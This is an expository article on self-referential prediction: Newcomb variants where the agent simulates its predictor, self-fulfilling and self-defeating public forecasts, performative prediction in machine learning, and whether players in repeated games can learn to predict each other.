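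The variant, known as "agent simulates predictor", gives the agent much more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor to find out whether the second box is full. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason that an agent like this will take both, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that can't simulate the predictor gets $1 million if the predictor correctly expects it to take one box.

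The weaker side can predict the stronger agent without repeating its calculations, because it only needs to know that the agent will take both boxes whatever their result.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two mathematical versions of the problem, one by Vladimir Slepnev. In both, the agent and the predictor search for proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions would earn it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the second box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone.

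In one version, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, and has no limit on the length of its proofs. The agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only through proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false about whole numbers. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will fill the second box exactly when the agent takes only that box. Taking only the second box is then worth $1 million, so the agent does that. The predictor has enough time to follow the agent's whole search, so it proves that the agent will take only the second box and fills it.

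The other version swaps their abilities. The agent can now use unlimited proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the predictor can use only limited proofs in ZFC. The agent can follow the predictor's whole search and find out whether the second box is full. It can then prove that taking both boxes will earn it $1,001,000 if the second is full and $1,000 if it is empty, and it takes both either way. The predictor can prove with a short argument that the agent will take both, so it leaves the second box empty.

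The agent that loses has more computing power but also weaker axioms, so the two versions differ in more than computing power. One commenter pointed out that this agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Without a reason to trust the predictor's reasoning, the agent may be right to take both boxes.

Slepnev also devised a game in which the same disadvantage appears without any formal proofs. In the version retold in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate the human completely.

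Suppose the program always chooses the best reply to the number it foresees. A human who knows this can write 9. The program foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. (Writing 10 would be risky for the human, since the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.) The human can't simulate the program but can predict its number by knowing how it responds. If the program instead ignored its forecast and always wrote 5, and the human knew that, the human's best choice would also be 5, and the program would earn 5 instead of 1.

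## Can a forecast stay correct once it is published?

If a traffic service announces that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and fill it up. A forecast that makes itself false is called *self-defeating*. Forecasts can also be *self-fulfilling*, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give both examples in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on forecasts that influence the events they predict.

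The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this problem ruled out economic forecasting. In a 1928 thesis, he argued that any economic forecast from a respected source will change what people do, and so change the result. If farmers hear that wheat will be expensive next year, for instance, they may plant more of it and bring the price down. Eclipse forecasts don't have this problem, because announcing an eclipse has no effect on whether it happens.

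Morgenstern also described a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories, in which Holmes takes a train to Dover to escape Moriarty. If Moriarty expects to catch him there, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on until Dover, and so on without end.

A public forecast can turn out wrong because people react to it, which makes it self-defeating, or because the forecaster made a mistake. The pollster George Gallup forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 US presidential election. Dewey lost, and Scriven counts the forecast as self-defeating, but Gallup may simply have misjudged the voters. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that reactions to forecasts make theories about society hard to test. People acting on a theory's forecasts can make a bad theory look right or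 a good one look wrong.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Three economists answered Morgenstern in two papers published in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon considered forecasts of elections. Simon studied *bandwagon* effects, where voters move towards the candidate they expect to win, and *underdog* effects, where they move towards the one they expect to lose. All three concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction and still be right.

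Suppose half the voters in a two-candidate election ignore forecasts, and 60 percent of them support candidate A. The other half copy the forecast, so if it gives A a share *p*, then a share *p* of them vote for A. A's actual share is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If a pollster publishes 0.45, A gets 0.525 and wins an election that the pollster expected A to lose. If the pollster publishes 0.6, A gets 0.6. The pollster can find this figure by setting the forecast equal to the result, *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and solving for *p*. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point* in mathematics.

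Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which can't affect the result because nobody hears them. The correct private forecast may differ from the correct public one. If the copiers would split evenly without a forecast to copy, A would get 0.55. But a pollster who published 0.55 would be wrong, because A would then get 0.575.

A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why with a drawing of a square, in which the published share runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the actual share runs from 0 to 1 up the side. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two shares are equal, and a curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the public's response.

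At the left edge, the forecast is 0 and the result can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecast is 1 and the result can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true. In the election above, the curve is a straight line that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and crosses the diagonal at 0.6. For several figures at once, such as the shares of five parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

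Philosophers have disputed whether this mathematics applies to real elections, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) attempts to refute Simon's argument. Critics have objected that votes come in whole numbers, so no real response is continuous. The objection matters little if adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, because at least one possible forecast will then be off by no more than one vote.

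One vote can decide an election, though. Suppose 101 people vote, and publishing a forecast of *n* votes for A always results in 101 − *n* votes for A. A forecast of 50 votes produces 51, and a forecast of 51 produces 50. Each forecast is off by only one vote but names the wrong winner.

### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem proves that a correct figure exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know the whole response to the forecast, including how many people will believe it. In the example, suppose only half of the copiers believe the forecast and the rest split evenly. The self-consistent figure is then about 0.567, and if a pollster publishes 0.6, A will get 0.575.

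*Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* calls the research on whether polls cause bandwagon effects surprisingly limited.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a more realistic, general model of markets under uncertainty. Here too, there may be no statistically correct forecast to publish, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

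### A person who does the opposite

If a forecaster announces whether a person will go left or right, and the person always does the opposite, no definite forecast can be correct, as with the box with two lights. The pencil argument doesn't apply because there is nothing between left and right for a curve to pass through.

The forecaster could announce a probability instead. Suppose the person goes right on hearing that the probability of left is above 50 percent, and left otherwise. The response curve then runs along the top of the square to the middle, drops straight to the bottom and never touches the diagonal. A forecast of exactly 50 percent makes the person go left every time. One choice can't show that this forecast is wrong, but 20 choices can, because a fair coin would give 20 lefts in a row only about once in a million attempts.

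If the person instead chooses by tossing a coin on hearing "50 percent", the forecast is correct. People can infer from it that about 50 of the next 100 choices will be left, and that betting on either direction at even odds won't make money in the long run. But it doesn't help anyone guess the next choice, and its Brier score is 0.25 whatever the person does.

Scriven argued that an agent can defy statistical forecasts as easily as definite ones. If the forecaster predicts that the agent will choose from one half of its options *r* percent of the time, the agent can choose from that half 100 − *r* percent of the time. This rule fails at 50 percent, because following it makes the forecast come true. To defy that forecast as well, the agent needs a discontinuous rule, such as one that switches to always choosing from that half when the forecast is 50 percent.

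Jumps also occur when nobody is trying to defy the forecast. Some schools predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 70 percent, and a student has a 65 percent chance without help and a 75 percent chance with it. Any single prediction will be wrong, because the student gets help and has a 75 percent chance if the school predicts less than 70 percent, but gets no help and has a 65 percent chance if it predicts 70 percent or more.

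The school can do better by randomising, for example by predicting 69.9 percent for half of such students and 70.1 percent for the other half. Half of them would get help, and on average 70 percent would graduate, which matches the average prediction. Perdomo (2025) proves a general version of this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. No matter how people react, a forecaster who may randomise can learn to make forecasts that pass a wide range of calibration tests.

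In the school example, though, the forecasts pass only tests that treat 69.9 and 70.1 percent as practically the same. Under ordinary calibration, they are different forecasts, and each is off by about five percentage points. Anyone who knew the cutoff and saw a student's prediction could make a more accurate one.

### Finding the right figure by trial

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish a figure, wait for the result and publish that result as the next forecast. This works for the election if the voters keep reacting in the same way, but it can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose a traffic service publishes the share *p* of drivers it expects to use a bridge, and the share that then uses it is 1.1 − 1.2*p*, or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. Both forecasters start with 0.45.

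| Round | Election forecast, where the result is 0.3 + 0.5*p* | Bridge forecast, where the result is 1.1 − 1.2*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.396 |
| 6 | 0.595 | 0.624 |
| 14 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.600 | 0 |

Each election result is half as far from 0.6 as the forecast was, so the forecasts approach 0.6. For the bridge, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but each result falls on the other side of 0.5 from the forecast and is 1.2 times as far away. In round 14 the service predicts that every driver will use the bridge, and none do. It then predicts that none will, and all of them do, so the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1.

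The same thing can happen to machine-learning models. A bank's model of credit risk, for example, affects what applicants report about themselves, and the bank then trains its next model on those reports. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this subject in *Performative Prediction*. They studied what happens when a forecaster repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. They proved that the models converge to a single stable one, which retraining no longer changes, if

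εβ/γ < 1.

The three symbols describe how strongly the data react and how much the best model changes as a result:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the furthest they can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which is the penalty for errors. The slope tells the forecaster which way to adjust the model, and how strongly.
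- γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. If it rises sharply, a shift in the data moves the best model only a little.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single published figure and a squared-error penalty, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is the steepness of the response, which is 0.5 for the election and 1.2 for the bridge.

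Convergence can be very slow if the ratio is close to 1. At 0.5, four rounds are enough to cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size, while at 0.99 it can take 230. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same ratio also determines whether forecasters can give reliable uncertainty ranges once the system has settled.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Another method may still work. For example, if the traffic service publishes the average of its last forecast and the last result, its forecasts go from 0.45 to 0.505 to 0.4995 and soon settle at 0.5.

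If the response to a single published figure is continuous, a forecaster can also find a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the range. If the result is higher than the forecast, a self-consistent forecast must lie above it, and if the result is lower, one must lie below it. Seven forecasts are enough to locate one to within a percentage point.

This search doesn't carry over to forecasts with many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the forecaster wants a precise enough answer, this is true even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. It is also true when the data respond linearly to the forecast. They also prove that any method based on retraining may need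 exponentially many rounds.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the forecaster randomise. One of its examples has the same response as the person who goes right on hearing a probability above 50 percent and left otherwise. A forecaster who always repeats the last result will alternate between 0 and 1 and be wrong every time. If the forecaster instead starts from 0 and then publishes the share of past choices that were left, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching one half.

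Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for any *no-regret* method, one whose average error is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best single forecast in hindsight. If the forecaster picks at random from the forecasts the method has produced, no single forecast would do much better on the outcomes that this random choice leads to. The proof makes no assumption about how people react.

A stable mixture may still be of little use for predicting the next action. In the example, the person alternates between left and right, while the forecaster eventually predicts "about 50 percent" every time.

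### Is the self-consistent forecast the best one to publish?

A forecaster can sometimes get a better score by publishing a forecast that isn't self-consistent. Suppose someone announces the probability *p* that a new company will survive its first year, and investors react so that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The self-consistent forecast is 60 percent, because announcing it makes the true probability 60 percent. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. If the forecaster instead announces that survival is certain, the true probability rises to 80 percent and the average score improves to 0.20, even though one in five such companies will fail.

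The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters who can't influence an event get their best expected score by stating what they believe. This no longer holds once the forecast affects the event. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster can then score better by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second *steering*, to distinguish it from learning about the world as it is.

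In an extreme case from Perdomo, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher figure is calibrated on average, but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst available. Forecasting 0 percent makes the event happen 1 percent of the time and gives a score of 0.01.

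There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose that, whatever they hear, 10 percent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week and another 10 percent will leave it there. The remaining 80 percent will withdraw if they expect more than half of all customers to do so. If everyone believes the forecast, it will be correct whether it says that 10 percent will withdraw or that 90 percent will. The condition εβ/γ < 1 rules out such cases because it guarantees that only one stable forecast exists.

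Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do *trackers*, and people who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, *hermits*. In a group of trackers, a public forecast can come true if everyone believes it, even when no correct private forecast is possible. The forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe the forecast. In a group with many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. The forecaster doesn't need to know how many people believe it, because in Palacio-Vera's model people revise their expectations after each mistake.

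Most of the bank's customers are trackers, so a trusted forecaster can choose whether there is a run on the bank. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would be equally accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

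## Can adaptive players learn to predict one another?

People who never hear a forecast can still react to what the forecaster does because of it. So when two players try to learn each other's habits as they play, their learning can change those habits.

Game theorists use repeated games to study whether players' forecasts become correct in the long run. In these games, the same players play the same small game forever and see everything that has happened so far. In an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the other's, and a common explanation of how players reach one is that they learn what to expect from one another.

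### When learning works

The best-known positive result is from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a belief that assigns a probability to each policy the opponent might have. After every round, the player updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of policies that made the observed action likely. The player always follows the policy with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the initial beliefs are compatible with the policies the players chose, the players' forecasts of one another become accurate and play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

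The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player's initial belief to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives a positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual policy. Suppose B always shows heads. A initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance of this and a 99 percent chance that B tosses a fair coin each round. After ten heads, A thinks it 91 percent likely that B always shows heads, and forecasts heads with 96 percent probability.

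That 1 percent also limits how often A can be badly wrong, whatever else A believes. The product of the probabilities A gave to each of B's actions is the probability A gave to the whole sequence at the start. This can't be less than 1 percent, because A gave that much to the policy that produced the sequence. Each time A gives B's actual choice a probability of 50 percent or less, the product at least halves, and seven halvings would take it below 1 percent. So this can happen at most six times, even if the game never ends.

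Kalai and Lehrer's full condition is slightly weaker than a grain of truth. Young (2007) explains in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that it is enough for players never to rule out anything that has a positive probability of happening.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, which may never come, or until the player defects, and will then defect forever. A player who is confident that the other will first defect in round 50 does best to defect from round 49. That is a policy of the same kind, so the other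 player considered it possible. The two learn to predict each other, and end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

This no longer holds if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. The best reply is then no longer one of the policies they consider possible.

### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar (1997) argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. In many games, if the players are open-minded in a sense he defines, each will choose a policy to which the opponent had assigned zero probability.

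His example is matching pennies, where A wins if the pennies match and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other may be following one of three policies: always heads, always tails, or tossing a fair coin. A player who believes this can learn to predict any of the three. But a player who expects to learn something should use it, and none of the three policies depends on what the other player has done. For example, A can do better by watching B's first choice and copying it from then on, and B can do better by watching A's first choice and then always showing the other side.

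If both start with heads, A expects more heads and shows heads again, while B switches to tails. A has now seen one head and one tail, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so A is certain that B is tossing a coin. Heads and tails then look equally good to A, so A may keep showing heads. B keeps showing tails, and A loses every round from then on without ever seeing a reason to change.

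Adding more policies to the list doesn't solve the problem. For any deterministic policy A uses, B could have a policy, hardly more complicated than A's, that works out A's next move and shows the other side. If A considers B's policy possible and can learn to predict it, A would eventually notice the losses and change sides. So A's original policy can be a best reply only if A was sure that B would not play this way. Randomising doesn't help A either, because a randomising policy is a best reply only if the deterministic policies it mixes are also best replies.

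Nachbar calls a set of policies *neutral* if, roughly speaking, it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, includes trivial variants of its members and doesn't require randomising. He proved that in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs allow players both to learn every policy in a neutral set and to find a best reply within it. The same holds for a wider class of games if the players are impatient enough. Nachbar generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

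Players could instead consider every possible policy, so that the best reply is included. But then they can't learn to predict every policy they consider. As in the diagonal argument about computer programs, for any forecasting method there is a policy that never randomises and never takes the action to which the method assigns the higher probability. With two actions, the forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

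Learning can still succeed under Nachbar's result. If two players start out certain that the other will toss a fair coin, both can do so, and both will be right. But they were already in equilibrium before the first round, so their success doesn't explain how players reach equilibrium, which learning was supposed to do.

### Ice cream, milkshakes and exact indifference

Kalai, Lehrer and Nachbar all ask what players believe about each other's policies. Foster and Young proved a theorem that holds whatever the players believe, provided they are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Their example is a version of matching pennies with snacks as prizes:

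| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

The two play once a day. Each knows how much they like each snack and how much they mind paying, but doesn't know this about the other. For now, we assume they care only about today's prize.

If neither player randomises today, they can't both have forecast well, because the one about to lose would have foreseen it and shown the other side. So both can forecast well only if at least one player randomises and the other has a good idea of the probabilities.

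A perfectly rational player randomises only if both sides are worth exactly the same. Suppose B values the chips at $1 and the coke at $1.20, and minds buying the cone as much as losing $1 and buying the milkshake as much as losing $1.10. If B thinks A will show heads with probability *p*, then

- heads is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* to B;
- tails is worth 1.2*p* − 1.1(1 − *p*) = 2.3*p* − 1.1 to B.

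Heads and tails are worth the same to B only if *p* is exactly 21/43, or about 0.48837. If B's forecast is 0.488, heads is worth about a sixth of a cent more than tails, and B will certainly show heads.

B would be indifferent only if its forecast happened to have exactly the right value for its tastes. The forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and on what the players have done so far. Each round has four possible results, so ten rounds have 4^10, or about a million, possible histories, and B has at most that many possible forecasts for the eleventh. But B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range. For each forecast, the tastes that make B exactly indifferent are like a line with no width on a dartboard, which a dart has no chance of hitting. The chance of hitting any of a million such lines is still zero, as is the chance of hitting any of the lines for all future rounds.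 So the probability that B is ever indifferent is zero, and the same is true of A.

B's liking for coke is no evidence about what A will do, since A knows about it only through B's past choices, which B's forecast already takes into account. The forecast therefore can't depend on B's tastes in the way that exact indifference would require, so we have no reason to expect it to drift towards 21/43 by itself.

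So in every round at least one player has a bad forecast. If the prize is always a dollar and both players know it, the problem disappears, because each can forecast 50 percent heads and be exactly indifferent. The economist James Jordan introduced this argument in 1993, but only for players who ignore the future.

### The theorem

Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who look ahead. Two players play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both use all their actions some of the time. Before the first round, a small random amount is added to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range between −λ/2 and λ/2. If λ is 2 cents, for instance, a one-dollar payoff could become anything from 99 cents to $1.01. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only the amounts added to their own payoffs. They then play the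 resulting game forever.

In round *t*, a player forecasts the opponent's next action with probabilities *p*_t, while the opponent will actually choose with probabilities *q*_t. The player *learns to predict* if the average squared error over the first *T* rounds,

(|*p*_1 − *q*_1|² + … + |*p*_T − *q*_T|²) / *T*,

goes to zero as *T* grows, with probability one. By this standard, a forecast of 50 percent for a fair coin has no error, whichever way the coin lands. A player may also make mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Someone who is badly wrong in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still learns to predict, but someone who is badly wrong once in every hundred rounds doesn't.

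Foster and Young studied perfectly rational players who care at least slightly less about each round than about the one before and who base their forecasts on the actions they observe. They proved that if λ is small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles close to equilibrium. Better statistics or a longer record won't help, because the theorem covers every method of forecasting from past actions.

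The theorem requires the uncertainty to be small because large changes to the payoffs could turn matching pennies into a different game, in which some pair of definite choices is stable. As long as the game stays close to matching pennies, any uncertainty of this kind, even a thousandth of a cent, is enough for the theorem to hold.

### What patience adds to the proof

Two patient players, A and B, might find a predictable pattern that doesn't require randomising, such as taking turns to win. Foster and Young rule this out by using the fact that either player can guarantee an average payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin every day. When it is A's turn, B would do better to win that day too and toss a coin from then on. A can't deter this, because A can't push B's average much below zero after that.

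The general proof follows the same idea. If both players learned to predict, there would eventually be a long stretch in which both forecasts were almost always nearly right. In a game where one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, two people with nearly correct forecasts can't both expect to win. Since each can secure about zero, neither can expect much more than that. But if A were almost certain to show heads on some day in this stretch, B would foresee it, win that day and toss a coin afterwards, which is worth clearly more than zero. So both players must be randomising throughout the stretch. (A single day matters less to a more patient player, so λ may need to be smaller for this step to work.)

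Randomising still requires indifference, but a patient player must be indifferent between whole futures. If A randomises in each of the next 100 rounds, then showing heads in all of them must be worth exactly as much to A as showing tails in all of them, including the value of whatever A would do afterwards. A's later choices also depend on A's payoffs, so the condition for indifference is no longer a simple equation like the one for the snacks.

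Foster and Young solve this by making the stretch so long that what comes after it hardly matters. With a stretch that long, raising A's payoffs for heads while holding everything else fixed always raises the advantage of heads. That advantage can therefore equal zero at only one point, and a random draw has zero probability of landing exactly there.

### What an observer can still predict

The theorem is about players' forecasts of each other. A silent observer may predict much better, as *fictitious play* shows. In this simple learning rule, each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing heads and tails in the same proportions as in the past, and picks the best reply.

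Suppose A begins matching pennies with a slight hunch that B will show heads, and B begins with an equally slight hunch that A will show tails. A then plays in ever longer runs of 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, while B plays 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and so on. After 820 rounds, A has shown heads 390 times, or 48 percent, and the share keeps approaching one half. B therefore puts the chance that A will show heads next at close to 50 percent, although A never randomises. An observer who always guesses that A will repeat the last choice is right 800 times out of 819.

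The observer keeps this advantage only by staying out of the game. If B changed its choices to exploit A's long runs, those runs would change in response.

Nachbar attributes the players' failure to the fact that each wrongly assumes the other ignores the past, when both use it to choose every action. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of their actions still match the equilibrium. In some games with more actions or players, these frequencies never settle, and some other learning rules produce chaos.

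Many games are also much easier for the players than matching pennies. Suppose two drivers meet every day on a narrow road and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Once each expects the other to keep left, keeping left is clearly best, and a slight preference for the view on one side doesn't change that. Neither driver has to randomise, so the argument about exact indifference doesn't apply.

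Foster and Young have a weaker result for every game with finitely many players and actions. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, there is always some chance that someone never learns to predict, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit and large enough amounts could turn any game into something like matching pennies. This chance may be tiny, and the result doesn't give its size.

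### Players who settle for almost the best

According to Young, the theorem can fail unless the unknown payoffs come from a continuous range and the players optimise exactly. If all payoffs were in whole cents, for example, players could tailor their forecasts to the possible values. Young thinks it realistic that people know only roughly what others want, but sees little or no evidence that anyone optimises exactly.

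A real person probably wouldn't always show heads for an extra sixth of a cent. They might show heads 54 percent of the time for that amount and nearly always for an extra ten cents. Game theorists call this a *smoothed* best reply. It lets players randomise without being exactly indifferent, which is what the proof rules out.

In 2003, Foster and Young, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, used players of this kind to get around their own theorem. In the simple version that Young describes, each player treats the opponent as someone with fixed probabilities and works as follows:

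1. Pick a hypothesis about the opponent's probabilities at random.
2. Play a smoothed best reply to it.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/*s*, where *s* is a large number.
4. Once a test starts, record how often the opponent chooses each action over the next *s* rounds. If the frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a set tolerance, pick a new hypothesis at random. Otherwise, keep the old one.

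If *s* is large enough and the tolerance small enough, the players spend nearly all their time close to equilibrium. For example, with prizes in dollars, one can choose the settings so that in at least 95 percent of rounds neither player could gain more than 5 cents by choosing differently. The players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

The method works because the players abandon hypotheses that don't fit and usually keep those that do. If A's hypothesis is wrong, a test will probably reject it, and A's next hypothesis will change how A plays, which may make B's hypothesis wrong as well. The search ends only when both players hold hypotheses that fit how the other is playing. They then keep them for a long time, until a test rejects a good hypothesis by chance and the search begins again.

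This can be very slow. If each player has a 1 in 10 chance of picking a suitable hypothesis, both will succeed only about once in 100 joint attempts, and with *s* at 1,000 each attempt takes at least 1,000 rounds of testing. In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), players also experiment with new hypotheses at random, more often when their payoffs are low. This process also leads to approximate equilibria.

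Players can even reach equilibrium without making any forecasts. In a method called *regret testing*, a player picks probabilities for its actions at random, uses them for many rounds and then checks whether always taking one action would have earned much more. If so, the player picks new probabilities. When both players in a two-person game do this, they too spend nearly all their time close to equilibrium. Young describes such players as getting there more or less by accident. So two players being in equilibrium doesn't show that they have learned to predict each other.

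The random search is important. Young cites a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no rule leads to equilibrium in every game if players don't know each other's payoffs and their behaviour depends only on the last *s* rounds.

### Do players need to be able to learn everything?

Rational players may not need to be as open-minded as Nachbar required. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that they only have to learn to predict other rational players. Nachbar required them to be able to learn every policy in the set, including ones no sensible opponent would choose.

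For example, the policy that would most harm a driver who always keeps left is to block the road every day by taking that driver's side of it. But an opponent who did this would never get through either. If the opponent is rational, the driver can safely assign this policy zero probability and will never need to learn it. If both drivers expect the other to keep left, the best reply for each is to keep left, which the other already considered possible.

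In matching pennies, however, the opponent's policy that harms a player most also wins every round. The player can't dismiss that policy as irrational, so Norman's weaker condition doesn't help. The condition does allow rational learning in many coordination games, but problems remain if players care little about the future.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of policies that contains a player's best replies to its beliefs about which of those policies its opponent is using. The set of all policies a computer program can carry out doesn't work, because a program that plays a best reply has to work out what its opponent will do. If the opponent is doing the same, each simulates the other simulating it, without end.

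Their solution gives every program access to an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can use it to check whether some program's probability of outputting "1" is greater than a given number, such as 50 percent. The oracle has to be right even about programs that use it.

The oracle avoids contradiction by randomising some of its answers. Otherwise, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to answer "1" or "0", and then do the opposite. When the true probability exactly equals the number in the question, here 50 percent, the oracle may give either answer. If it says "1" half the time, the program answers "0" half the time, so the true probability is exactly 50 percent and the oracle has made no mistake. Its answer is a self-consistent forecast, like the 50 percent forecast for someone who tosses a coin on hearing it. The oracle also assigns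 answers to programs that would otherwise run forever.

A player can use the oracle to find a best reply. Suppose heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that answers "1" with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 50 percent. The oracle answers yes, so the player shows heads. If the two sides are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, but then both choices are equally good. The best reply is therefore a policy that a program with the oracle can carry out, so the players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

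In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved this for the repeated games Kalai and Lehrer studied, and gave a proof. In matching pennies, very impatient players with such beliefs eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, which rest on different assumptions. Nachbar assumed that if players consider a randomising policy, they also consider a definite policy that always picks one of the actions it might take. With a reflective oracle, some randomising policies have no such counterpart among those the players consider. Foster and Young assumed that payoffs could be any number in a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues allow only numbers a program can calculate. The oracle can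 also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so players can be indifferent between them without a coincidence.

### Unknown games

Both papers also consider players who don't know what game they are in, or even that they have an opponent. A grain of truth is not enough for these players, because they may be too afraid to experiment. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could do better, but each believes that any change would almost certainly mean earning nothing ever again. Because neither tries a change, they never find out that this belief is false.

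Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, the player picks a possible world at random, weighted by how likely each seems, and acts for a while as if that world were real. This makes the player try actions that look unpromising. If every player does this, the probability that each is close to a best reply approaches 100 percent in any game that a program can run. Even then, the players typically don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise, so they may know each other's behaviour without knowing each other's policies.

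### What "limit-computable" leaves out

No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right answer. But there is no general way to know when an estimate has become accurate. Someone who calculates π can know that the first ten digits are right, but an estimate from this program might stay at 0.9 for a billion steps and then move to 0.5.

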